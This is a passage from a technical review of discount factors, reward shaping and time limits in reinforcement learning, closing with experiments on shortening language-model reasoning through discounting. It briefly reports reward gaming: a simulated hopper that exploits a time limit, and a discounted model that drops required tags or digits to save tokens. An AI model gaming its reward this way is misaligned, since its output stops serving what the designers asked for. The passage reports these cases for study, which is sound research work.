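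Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which progress rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. In the maze it might be the share of the route behind the agent, and in a programming task the share of acceptance checks that the code passes. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode that runs through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

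[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for all policies that start in s₀. If Φ(s_T) is zero, shaping therefore shifts the return of every episode by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of progress reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

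Under this rule, no policy can raise its return by repeating a cycle. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual moves around the cycle can earn positive rewards, but the other moves cancel them.

Each step normally subtracts the potential of the state before it, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that no step follows the final state, so its potential stays in the return. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start of the maze, 0.9 at a pit close to the exit and 1 at the exit. At γ = 0.99, an agent that falls into the pit on step 10 keeps 0.9 × 0.99^10, or 0.81. An agent that reaches the exit on step 100 gets 0.37 for its success and 0.37 in leftover potential, or 0.74 in all, so falling into the pit gives the higher return. Setting the potential to zero in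 both final states changes the returns to 0 and 0.37. The leftover potential can't be treated as a constant because, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out, the agent's actions influence where the episode ends.

According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), if the final potential is set to zero and success is the only other reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. GRPO scores only whole attempts, so it would learn nothing from the shaping. Methods that judge individual steps can still benefit. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so a critic that starts from zero in the shaped task is in the same position as one that starts from the estimate Φ in the original task, which leaves it less to learn if Φ is a good estimate.

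The guarantee applies only to discounted return, so if a low γ wrongly ranks B above A, correct shaping preserves that error.

### Why plain differences fail

Without discounting, rewarding the simple difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) works largely as intended, because the differences add up to final progress minus initial progress. With discounting, an agent can increase its return by moving back and forth. Gaining a unit of progress at step t adds γ^t to the return, and losing it on the next step subtracts γ^(t+1), which leaves a net gain of γ^t(1−γ). Repeating this forever from the start of the episode adds 1/(1+γ), about half a unit at γ = 0.99. The corrected reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), removes this gain. If Φ goes from 0 to 1 and back, the two rewards are γ and −1, and they cancel exactly because the second is discounted by one more factor of γ.

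The longer the agent keeps its progress before losing it, the larger the error. Suppose the agent receives 1 for reaching a halfway mark, −1 for falling back from it and 1 for succeeding, again with γ = 0.99. One policy reaches the mark on step 10, falls back on step 500 and never succeeds. Its discounted return is 0.91 − 0.007, or about 0.91. A slower policy reaches the mark on step 100 and succeeds on step 200, for a discounted return of 0.37 + 0.14, or 0.51. Without discounting, their returns are 0 and 2, so discounting reverses their order.

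Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, encounters this problem in a system that edits topological summaries of data one point at a time. Without discounting, rewards for each edit's improvement add up to the total improvement. With discounting they don't, so Nasrin recommends either one reward at the end or the corrected differences. The corrected differences can only supplement a final reward, because with a final potential of zero they add up to the same constant for every policy and so don't favor any policy on their own.

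Bonuses given on every step are even riskier. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which concerns reward functions written by language models, warns that they can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. Suppose an agent in the cell next to the exit can collect 1 by leaving, or stay and collect a bonus b on every step, for a discounted total of b/(1−γ). Staying gives a higher return once b exceeds 1−γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999, so here a γ closer to 1 makes the problem worse. A bonus given only once, for a milestone, can't accumulate in this way, but it may still change which policy is best.

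### Stopping the clock is not the same as finishing

An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination means the task is over, because the agent has reached the exit or fallen into the pit. Truncation means a time limit stopped the run while the task was still open. A bootstrapping critic has to treat the two differently. Its usual target is r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is its prediction for the next state. At a termination, no further reward can follow, so the target is r alone.

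Suppose a time limit stops the maze robot 20 steps from the exit. At γ = 0.99, continuing from there is worth 0.99^19, or about 0.83. If the software records the cutoff as a termination, this run trains the critic to value that position at 0. The next run may pass through the same position with enough time to reach the exit, which trains the critic to value it at 0.83. The critic receives the same input in both cases, so its estimate ends up somewhere in between.

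*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that the critic's correct target at the cutoff depends on the purpose of the time limit. If the limit exists only to give training more varied starting points, the critic should use r + γv(s′), as on any other step. If the limit is part of the task, a value of 0 at the cutoff is correct, but the agent needs the remaining time as part of its input. The same distinction determines whether a shaping potential must be zero at the cutoff. It must be zero if the return stops there, but not if the critic keeps predicting past the cutoff, because those predictions account for the leftover potential.

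Pardo and colleagues demonstrate the error on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, γ is 0.99 and episodes last at most 3 steps. An agent that knows how much time is left walks to the nearest goal if it can arrive in time and otherwise stays put. An agent without this information always sets out for the nearest goal. In training, it bootstraps from the next cell two times out of three, so value spreads to cells farther from the goals. By their formula, cells one to four moves from the larger goal get values of about 49, 31, 20 and 12, although an agent four moves away can't reach the goal in three steps. A third agent, which treats the time limit as only a training device, learns to head for the more valuable goal.

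Another of their tests rewards only success. A car stuck in a queue has to reach an exit 9 places ahead. Staying in line has a 50% chance of advancing the car. Overtaking has an 80% chance of advancing it, but also a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode. The sensible amount of risk depends on the time left. The agent that could observe the time left learned to adjust its risk accordingly, while agents that couldn't learned fixed mixtures of staying in line and overtaking, which varied with the random seed.

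Pardo and colleagues compared a standard algorithm with and without the remaining time in its input on 19 simulated control tasks. At γ = 0.99, the version without it often performed as well at first but then levelled off, because better policies reached the time limit more often. At γ = 1, its performance often collapsed. Discounting had partly hidden the conflict between runs that were cut off early and late. A designer who follows the advice to set γ = 1 when success probability is the objective therefore has more reason to include the remaining time in the critic's input.

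An agent that can observe how much time remains will learn to exploit the time limit. In one small example, jumping gives a reward of +1 but traps the agent in a state that gives −1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, so that the penalties fall after the episode ends. A simulated one-legged hopper similarly learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This behavior is right for a race over a fixed time but useless for a robot that has to keep going. When the time limit was treated as part of the training setup and not part of the task, a hopper trained on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

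### How far discounted return can stray from total return

All these additions raise the same general question: if a designer wants the highest total return and trains on the discounted one, how much can the result lose? Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss by a sum of three terms. Two of them shrink to zero as the critic learns to predict discounted returns accurately. The remaining one is

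2 · L · √ξ · (1−γ) · M,

where L is the length of the longest possible episode, M is a limit on the size of the critic's values, and ξ, which is at least 1, grows as the training data cover the relevant situations less evenly. More training doesn't reduce this term, since it reflects the choice of objective.

The bound is loose. For a success-only task with L = 500, M = 1 and ξ = 1, the most favourable value, the term is 10 at γ = 0.99, which is too large to be informative. It falls to 0.05 only at γ = 0.99995, a requirement about twice as strict as the condition that Adalat and colleagues derived from the time limit alone. If states can recur without end, L is infinite, and so is the bound for every γ below 1. The theorem then gives no protection, but there may still be no actual loss.

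Yin and colleagues give an example, with two states and an exit, in which discounting leads to an actual loss. Moving from the first state to the second costs 1. From there, the agent can leave at a cost of 1 or return to the first state for a reward of γ. Leaving gives a discounted return of −1 − γ, while cycling forever gives −1, so cycling has the higher discounted return. Without discounting, each lap loses 1 − γ, so cycling forever has a total return of minus infinity, while leaving has a total return of −2. They conclude that raising γ can't close this gap.

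But the reward for returning equals γ, so changing γ also changes the task. If we fix that reward at 0.99, leaving becomes the better choice once the discount factor exceeds about 0.9967. The example supports the weaker claim that for any γ the designer picks, there is some task for which it is too low. This claim is already familiar from tasks with a single reward.

Their data from simulated control tasks show the practical problem more clearly. They plotted the total return of recorded episodes against the discounted return at γ = 0.97, an effective horizon of about 33 steps. Episodes with the same discounted return differed widely in total return, and an algorithm given only the discounted return can't identify which of them had the higher totals.

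One remedy they study is to give the end of an episode a value other than zero. In the two-state example, a value of 2/γ at the exit raises the return for leaving to −1 + γ, which beats cycling. When every step has the same reward c, their theorem gives an exact threshold of c/(1−γ) in deterministic environments. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the threshold is −100, which is the return for never finishing. The agent hurries to the exit if the exit value is above −100 and stays away if it is below. They checked this on Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing up to a given height. Agents reached the height in under 100 steps with an exit value of 0, but never within the 500-step limit with −100.1. When rewards vary, the safe ranges for the exit value depend on transition probabilities that a designer rarely knows.

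Their more practical method rewrites the recorded rewards. It sorts past episodes by total return, sorts their discounted returns separately, and pairs the two lists in order. If three episodes have total returns of 100, 200 and 300 and discounted returns of 5, 8 and 6, the new discounted returns are 5, 6 and 8. For the better episodes, the method also enforces a minimum slope, so that a higher total return always gives a noticeably higher discounted return. It then adds a constant to every reward in an episode so that the discounted sum equals its new value. For later episodes, it finds the new discounted return by interpolation.

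Yin and colleagues turned this method on halfway through training, using three standard algorithms and five random seeds per setting. At γ = 0.97, it improved results in all their environments, and in a lunar-landing task the results came close to those at γ = 0.99. In walking tasks of up to 8,000 steps, it outperformed both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 by the end of training. They attribute the weaker results at γ = 0.999 to discounted returns above 1,000, which are hard for the critic's network to fit. However, the method's minimum slope needs tuning. In the continuous version of the landing task, one algorithm's mean score fell from 218 to 119 as the slope rose from 0.1 to 0.4, with a standard deviation of 108 at 0.4.

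Ranking every successful episode above every failed one would not fix the tradeoff between reliability and speed. In the maze, every success already has a higher discounted return than every failure. Policy B still outscores policy A at γ = 0.99 because the error comes from averaging returns over many episodes.

### Tasks without episodes

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection about tasks that never end, such as controlling the temperature of a data center. A policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest discounted return from every state. A table with a separate entry for each state can represent such a policy, but a neural network of limited size generally can't. One policy the network can represent is then better in some states and another is better elsewhere, and the definition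 gives no way to choose between them. Comparing their returns from the starting state would allow a choice, but an agent that runs for years may never see that state again.

This part of the objection doesn't apply to episodic tasks. Each episode starts over, so any two policies can be compared by their average return from the start. The rest of the objection still applies, because γ still changes which policy has the higher return. Naik and colleagues add that tasks with extremely long episodes and sparse rewards are only nominally episodic.

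They recommend maximizing the average reward per step instead, which needs no discount factor. This objective can also keep an agent from reaching the goal. In the row of six positions, idling costs 1 per step and the walk to the goal averages 3 per step, so an agent that minimizes average cost stays put. Georgiev and colleagues consider a version in which the agent collects a bonus each time it reaches the goal and then returns to the start. The bonus must be large enough to make the trip worthwhile, but if it is too large, the agent may prefer a shorter, higher-cost route so that it can collect the bonus more often.

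## Experiments that vary the discount factor in games, mazes and control

The_discount factor γ determines which policy has the highest discounted return, but a training algorithm may never find that policy, and γ also affects how close it gets. Experimenters therefore often train with one γ and score the result with another measure, usually total undiscounted return. The γ that gives the best score often differs from the one that matches the measure. For example, γ = 1 matches total return, but training at γ = 0.99 can produce an agent with a higher total return if the benefit of easier learning outweighs the harm from distorting the objective.

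### The discount that most implementations leave out

Discounting enters a policy-gradient method in two places. The return that follows each action is discounted from that action onwards. The policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction that raises expected discounted return, also multiplies the update for step t by γ^(t−1) (γ^t if steps are counted from 0), because everything from step t onwards is worth that much less at the start of the episode. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that practitioners usually omit this factor but keep the discounted critic.

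With a single reward of 1 at the end, the return from step t is γ^(T−t). The full formula multiplies this by γ^(t−1), so every decision has the same weight, γ^(T−1). The shortened formula omits that factor, so the weight is γ^(T−t), which is smallest for the first decision. In a 200-step escape from the maze at γ = 0.99, the full formula gives every move a weight of 0.14. The shortened formula gives the first move 0.14, the hundredth 0.37 and the last 1. If the run succeeded because of a good turn on step 3, the shortened formula gives that turn about a seventh of the credit it gives the final step through the exit.

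Leaving the factor out of the update changes the balance between early and late steps, but it doesn't correct how discounting trades reliability against speed. Suppose the first action commits the agent to policy A (95% success in 150 steps) or policy B (60% in 50 steps). The factor is 1 on the first step, so the update there is the same with or without it, and at γ = 0.99 it still favours B.

That balance matters little if the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, because extra emphasis on late states only makes their entries change faster. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Laroche and Tachet that the shortened update can still reach the best discounted policy in this case, given exact values. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so a change that improves the policy in late states can make it worse in early ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite a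 proof by Nota and Thomas that the shortened update is not the gradient of any fixed objective.

*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (Che, Vasan and Mahmood, 2023) gives an example in which the shortened update learns nothing. The environment alternates between two states forever, whatever the agent does. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other action gives the reverse. The policy has a single adjustable weight, so it chooses the first action with the same probability x in both states. Its expected discounted return is (2x−1)/(1+γ), which is highest at x = 1 because the agent starts in the first state and so receives the 1 before the −1. The shortened update weights both states equally, so the increase in x from one state cancels the decrease from the other. When Che and colleagues trained agents at γ = 0.9,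 only those with a correction for the missing factor learned the best policy. But every policy has an expected total return of zero over any even number of steps, so the failure doesn't matter here to a designer who cares about total return.

### Restoring the factor

Zhang and colleagues found that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) got a higher discounted return without the factor in 8 of 12 tasks, although restoring the factor should help on this measure if the full formula is correct. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The tasks paired two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with six values of γ from 0.9 to 0.995.

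Weighting step t by γ^t makes poor use of the data. Episodes in these tasks last up to 1,000 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the first 300 steps get 95% of the total weight. A robot running at step 700 needs much the same skills as at step 100, so this weighting nearly discards a lot of useful experience.

Zhang and colleagues then built versions of the tasks in which learning from late steps is misleading. They reversed the sign of the reward from roughly the point where γ^t drops below 0.05, a change that hardly affects the discounted return. In 10 of the 12 modified tasks, PPO without the γ^t factor did much worse than PPO with it.

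Another variant has two policies that share one network. The policy that controls the robot is updated with the factor γ^t, and the other is updated with the remaining weight, 1−γ^t. Late steps can then improve the network's internal features without directly changing how the robot acts. This variant outperformed the full formula in all 8 tasks where leaving out the factor had helped, and it roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them. With reversed rewards, it did about as well as the full formula. Leaving out the factor therefore seems to help mainly because the network learns better features from late steps, and it hurts performance when good behaviour late in an episode differs from good behaviour early on.

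Che and colleagues looked for a correction that still uses data from late in an episode. The plain factor, γ^t, gives a state a large weight when the agent visits it early and a tiny one when the agent returns later. They instead weight every visit to a state by the average of γ^t over all visits to that state, which a second network learns to predict. On four simulated robots, with ten random seeds each, the plain factor gave a lower total return than ordinary PPO, while the averaged correction matched ordinary PPO. On two control tasks, Point Mass and the continuous version of Mountain Car, the averaged correction clearly beat ordinary PPO.

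Che and colleagues suggest that those two tasks have more bias to correct because the states visited over an episode differ more from the starting states. Their measure of this difference is 0.56 for Mountain Car and 0.27 for Point Mass, but below 0.1 for three of the four robots. It is 0.28 for the fourth robot, Swimmer, yet the correction didn't improve results there within the training time. A maze's start and exit are also different places, so the missing factor may matter more in a maze than for a robot that repeats the same stride. These experiments don't separately test the case of a single final reward.

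### Why a shorter horizon is easier to learn

When the designer's objective is total return, the critic should also use γ = 1, and the extra factor disappears. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, averaged 30 runs per setting and scored the agents by total return. The best γ was below 1 in every task, and γ = 1 usually lowered performance. The agents could observe the elapsed time, so the confusion about time limits that Pardo and colleagues described does not explain the result.

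Noise partly explains why γ below 1 gave better results than γ = 1. The critic in Zhang and colleagues' standard version learns from the whole return that followed a state, which at γ = 1 includes the effects of every random event for up to 1,000 steps. They replaced this return with a bootstrapped target, which is exposed to the randomness of only one step. At γ = 1, this improved the results in four of the six tasks, but γ below 1 was still better with the new target.

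They next gave the critic extra data by sampling up to four additional actions at each state, recording where each one led, and averaging the resulting targets, which should reduce noise further. The extra samples had roughly the expected effect at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks. The extra targets depend on the critic's predictions for states it has not trained on, so the drop suggests that the critic generalizes worse at γ = 1.

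To separate the effect of horizon length from that of noise, Zhang and colleagues trained critics to predict the undiscounted sum of the next H rewards. When the network learned only the horizons up to H, the best H was usually below 1,024. When the network learned all 1,024 horizons but the algorithm used only the prediction for H, H = 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. A shorter horizon therefore helped only when the network did not also have to learn the long ones. They conclude that long-range predictions need internal features that are harder to learn, though they do not claim that the difficulty rises steadily with γ.

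The argument that discounting reduces noise is weaker when the only reward comes at the end. For a running robot, discounting removes the noise of distant rewards and keeps the nearby ones, which are often more informative about the current action. The maze has no nearby rewards to keep. If every success takes 150 steps, γ = 0.99 multiplies every return by 0.22, which shrinks the noise and the difference between success and failure by the same factor. If lengths vary, discounting can even add noise for a designer who wants only success. A policy that always succeeds has a total return of 1 in every run, but at γ = 0.99 its discounted return is 0.61 for a run of 50 steps and 0.22 for a run of 150.

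### Lower γ as a form of regularization

Regularization is a change to training that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of a small data set. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ in a bootstrapping critic is equivalent to a specific form of regularization. Let γₑ be the discount factor that the designer wants and γ the lower one used in training. The critic changes its prediction v(s) in proportion to r + γv(s′) − v(s). Multiplying this by γₑ/γ gives

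(γₑ/γ)r + γₑv(s′) − v(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)v(s).

The first three terms are an update at the intended γₑ with a slightly larger reward. The last term pulls v(s) towards zero, as would a penalty of λv(s)², where λ = (γₑ−γ)/(2γ). For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05 and the reward is 1.1 times the original. So a critic trained at 0.9 learns the same predictions as one trained at 0.99 with this penalty and larger reward, once the learning rate is adjusted to match.

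Large predictions based on little data are often due to chance, and the penalty shrinks them toward zero. But in a task that rewards only success, zero is also the correct value of a hopeless position, so the penalty makes every position look closer to hopeless.

Amit and colleagues tested training at a lower γ on randomly generated 4×4 grids, averaging over 1,000 grids per setting. They trained a critic on one to eight recorded runs of 50 steps and compared its predictions with the true values at γ = 0.99. With few runs, a lower γ made the predictions clearly more accurate. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and also when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, so that a short recording represented the whole grid poorly. A standard penalty on the size of the critic's parameters gave similar gains. Sparse-reward training often lacks the even coverage that makes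 a lower γ most useful, because an agent that rarely reaches the exit has little data from the cells around it.

Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that combines a policy network with critics. They limited training to at most 200,000 steps, used 20 random seeds per setting and scored the final policies by total return. With 200,000 steps, a γ of about 0.99 was best, and with less experience lower values generally did better. For Ant with 100,000 steps, the best γ was 0.8, an effective horizon of 5 steps. That γ matches the designer's objective very poorly, but with so little experience the critic could not make good use of a longer horizon.

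These results suggest that a γ chosen for a small amount of experience may be too low after more training. One response is to raise γ on a schedule during training. Amit and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, as a large-scale example from 2018.

### When the shortsighted policy is better

In the robot experiments, a lower γ helped the algorithm learn, but it can also improve the policy that a perfect algorithm would find. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) designed small grid tasks in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. For each γ, they took the policy with the highest discounted return over unlimited time and measured its total reward in the first 12 steps. They call the difference between this total and the best possible 12-step total the metric gap. Learning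 errors don't affect the gap because each policy is optimal for its γ.

In one task the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, and a high γ gives the smaller gap. In another, a low γ is better. A simplified version of the second task shows why. Suppose a small object worth 1 lies 3 steps to the left of the start and a large one worth 5 lies 5 steps to the right. An agent that goes left first collects the objects on steps 3 and 11. If it goes right first, it would reach them on steps 5 and 13, which is too late for the second object. For γ between about 0.45 and 1, discounted return favours going right because the large reward comes sooner. Below 0.45 it favours going left, and the agent collects both objects in time.

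The low γ succeeds here because it makes the agent take the nearest object first, which happens to give the shorter tour. This has little to do with the objective, since an agent that observed the remaining time and maximized total reward over the 12 steps would find the same route at γ = 1. Van Seijen and colleagues note that they would get a similar result without a time limit by counting how many steps the agent needs to collect everything. In a third task, wind blows the agent to the left 40% of the time, and the agent must weigh the risk of hitting a bad object against a longer detour. An intermediate γ is best there, but no γ completely closes the gap to optimal performance, because the best action depends on how much time is left.

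### Small differences between good and bad moves

Very low discount factors tend to fail with neural networks, even where the best policy is the same at every γ. Van Seijen and colleagues studied this in a row of 50 positions with a good exit on the left and a bad one on the right, where moving left is best from every position for any γ. They used Q-learning, which estimates the return for each action in each state and chooses the action with the highest estimate. They updated all states and actions in turn, so the agent did not have to discover the exits by chance.

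Every γ worked when each position had its own estimate. When neighbouring positions shared parameters, performance collapsed below a certain γ, and this threshold rose with the number of positions sharing a parameter.

The usual explanation involves the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. In a long corridor with a reward of 1 at the exit, the best move from d steps away is worth γ^(d−1). Moving away first takes two extra steps, so it is worth γ^(d+1), and the gap is γ^(d−1)(1−γ²). At γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.19 next to the exit and 0.001 fifty steps away. An algorithm would plausibly have trouble with differences this small.

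Van Seijen and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger. The threshold hardly changed. They also added 100 to all values, which makes the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and again saw no significant change.

Van Seijen and colleagues propose instead that the problem is how much the gap differs between states. In the corridor, the gap next to the exit is 175 times the gap fifty steps away at γ = 0.9, but only 1.6 times at γ = 0.99. Training a network to minimize squared error may produce errors of similar size in every state. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 is harmless next to the exit, but fifty steps away it can easily reverse the choice of action. They say this account of the errors is a possibility that needs further experiments.

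The remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. The logarithm of γ^(d−1) is (d−1)ln γ, which changes by the same amount with every step, so the gap becomes −2 ln γ at any distance from the exit, or 0.21 at γ = 0.9. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method first adds a small constant γ^k to each value, which lets it distinguish values up to roughly k steps from a reward. Averaging the logarithms of random outcomes would underestimate their mean, so the algorithm first averages on the ordinary scale with a small step size. It also learns separate estimates for positive and negative rewards.

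In the row of 50 positions, the logarithmic version worked at low discount factors where ordinary Q-learning had failed. Van Seijen and colleagues then added the method to DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep neural network, and tested it on 55 Atari games. On the six games they used to choose γ, the best value was 0.99 for ordinary DQN and 0.96 for the logarithmic version, which correspond to effective horizons of 100 and 25 steps. Much lower values, such as 0.5, did not help. The researchers doubt that a smaller metric gap alone explains the strong results at 0.96.

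Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the logarithmic method converges to the same policy as ordinary Q-learning with the same γ when each state has its own estimate. The method makes it easier to learn with a low γ without changing which policy is optimal at that γ. At γ = 0.99 it would still favour policy B over policy A, and might learn B more reliably.

### Forty rewards in two clusters

In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Samiei, Precup and Masset measured how the best γ changes with the layout of rewards. Their agent collects 40 items worth 1 each, which lie in two clusters of 20 at opposite ends of a grid. They varied the spread of each cluster (its standard deviation σ) from 1 to 10 cells, trained agents with ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The algorithm stores a separate value for each state and action,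 which avoids the difficulties of training a neural network.

After 9,900 episodes, the best γ was 0.938 (an effective horizon of about 16 steps) for σ from 1 to 5 and 0.969 (about 32 steps) for σ from 6 to 10. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can usually find the next item when items are close together, but it needs to look further ahead when they are more widely spaced. Higher discount factors also did better as the number of items per cluster fell from 20 to 2.

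Samiei, Precup and Masset also compared three tasks, this time with five seeds. The item-collecting task allows 5,000 steps, and the best horizons were again 16 and 32 steps. In the second task, the agent must reach a goal worth 40 points and avoid lava cells that each subtract 0.1, and horizons from 32 to 512 steps did best. The third task has four rooms, with eight small rewards and a jackpot of 36 points that disappears after 2,116 steps, and the best horizon was 128 steps. These differences led Samiei and colleagues to develop a method that learns to combine critics with different discount factors.

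At γ = 1, the return in all three tasks equals the number of points, which the researchers also used to score the agents. Yet γ = 1 was not among the best settings for any task. The action gap may explain this in the goal task. Ignoring any lava on the way, a step towards the goal and a step away have the same value at γ = 1 if the agent eventually reaches the goal, so the agent may wander until time runs out.

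The experiment's state representation may also favour short horizons. Samiei and colleagues describe the grid as fully observed, but they define a state by the agent's position and orientation, which do not record which items it has already collected. The value of a state then averages over visits when the nearby items are still there and visits when they are gone. This may harm long-horizon predictions more than short-horizon ones, in which case the best γ would be higher for an agent that could tell which items remain.

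### What a sweep of discount factors can establish

In a sweep, researchers train agents at several values of γ and compare the results. This can identify the best of those values for one task, algorithm and amount of training, provided that all agents are scored by the same measure. Discounted return at each agent's own γ would be an unfair score because policy A's return, for example, rises with γ even though its behaviour stays the same.

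An intermediate discount factor may also lead to the wrong choice when lower and higher values both lead to the right one. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, one branch of a fork gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the other gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn. The first branch has the higher total return, 10 against 0. The second has a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. A sweep limited to 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore miss the range where discounting favors the wrong branch.

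The best γ in a sweep can change while the designer's objective stays the same, so it also doesn't show that the signal matches that objective. DQN and its logarithmic version were both evaluated by score on the same six games, but the best discount factor was 0.99 for DQN and 0.96 for the logarithmic version. The objective was the same, so the difference came from the algorithms. In the experiments by Amit and colleagues, the best value changed with the amount of data, again with a fixed objective.

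Suppose a designer wants the highest success probability and sweeps γ with an algorithm that is unstable at long horizons. At γ = 0.999, the algorithm fails to learn policy A properly and succeeds 55% of the time. At γ = 0.99, it learns policy B perfectly and succeeds 60% of the time. The designer is right to choose 0.99 for this algorithm. But if the designer later improves the algorithm and keeps that γ, training will still favour B, and the agent will not reach policy A's 95% success rate. Repeating the sweep after the improvement could reveal this.

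The designer can also check the signal separately from training, by taking a few finished policies that differ in speed and reliability and running enough test episodes to estimate each one's success probability and discounted return at the chosen γ. If the two measures rank the policies differently, the signal does not match the objective at that γ, even if agents trained with it have scored best so far.

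## Experiments on the length of language-model reasoning

A version of the choice between policy A and policy B arises in language-model reasoning. A long chain of reasoning before the answer takes time and computing power, and it may or may not make the answer more likely to be correct. Some researchers have used a discount factor to shorten the reasoning. In GRPO, the algorithm many of them use, the effect of the discount can be quite different from what the theory predicts.

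### Length is free by default

A language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token counts as a step. The episode ends when the model stops or reaches a token limit, and a checker rewards only a correct final answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. A correct answer then has a return of 1 whether the model wrote 200 tokens or 2,000.

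The discount factors common in robot control would be far too low here, because a response can run to thousands of tokens. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, use 0.99984 and 0.99994 per token, which give effective horizons of roughly 6,000 and 17,000 tokens. (Discounting can also count whole turns instead of tokens, which *ProCredit* (2026) describes as a "length tax" on agents.)

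Even at γ = 1, a response can lose reward because of its length if it reaches the token limit. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined responses in which a small reasoning model was still reasoning at the limit of 8,192 tokens. In 23% of them, the model had already found the correct answer but kept checking it until it reached the limit, and on average about 61% of the reasoning came after the answer. Shorter reasoning can therefore raise measured accuracy simply because more responses finish within the limit.

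### Discounting the reasoning but not the answer

Ayoub and colleagues, whose theory predicts that a γ close enough to 1 shortens reasoning without costing accuracy, tested this on four language models. They trained each with GRPO, with and without discounting, and scored an attempt as

γ^K · c + f,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, K is the number of reasoning tokens, and f is a reward for correct formatting. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between tags, so K left out the final answer. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes saved tokens by omitting tags that the checker needed or by dropping zeros from long numbers.

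They also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a discounted model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. To choose γ, they trained at several values, kept the discounted runs whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run's, and picked the one with the shortest responses. They had tuned the other settings for the undiscounted runs, which if anything favours those runs.

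The two smaller models were tested on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The two larger ones were trained on a separate collection of mathematics problems and evaluated on four other tests.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, discounted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 | 22% |
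| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 | 21% |
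| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 | 14% |

Responses got shorter in all twelve comparisons. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, averaged over three training runs and ten test runs each, stayed within 0.3 points. That is good evidence that much of the reasoning on these problems was unnecessary.

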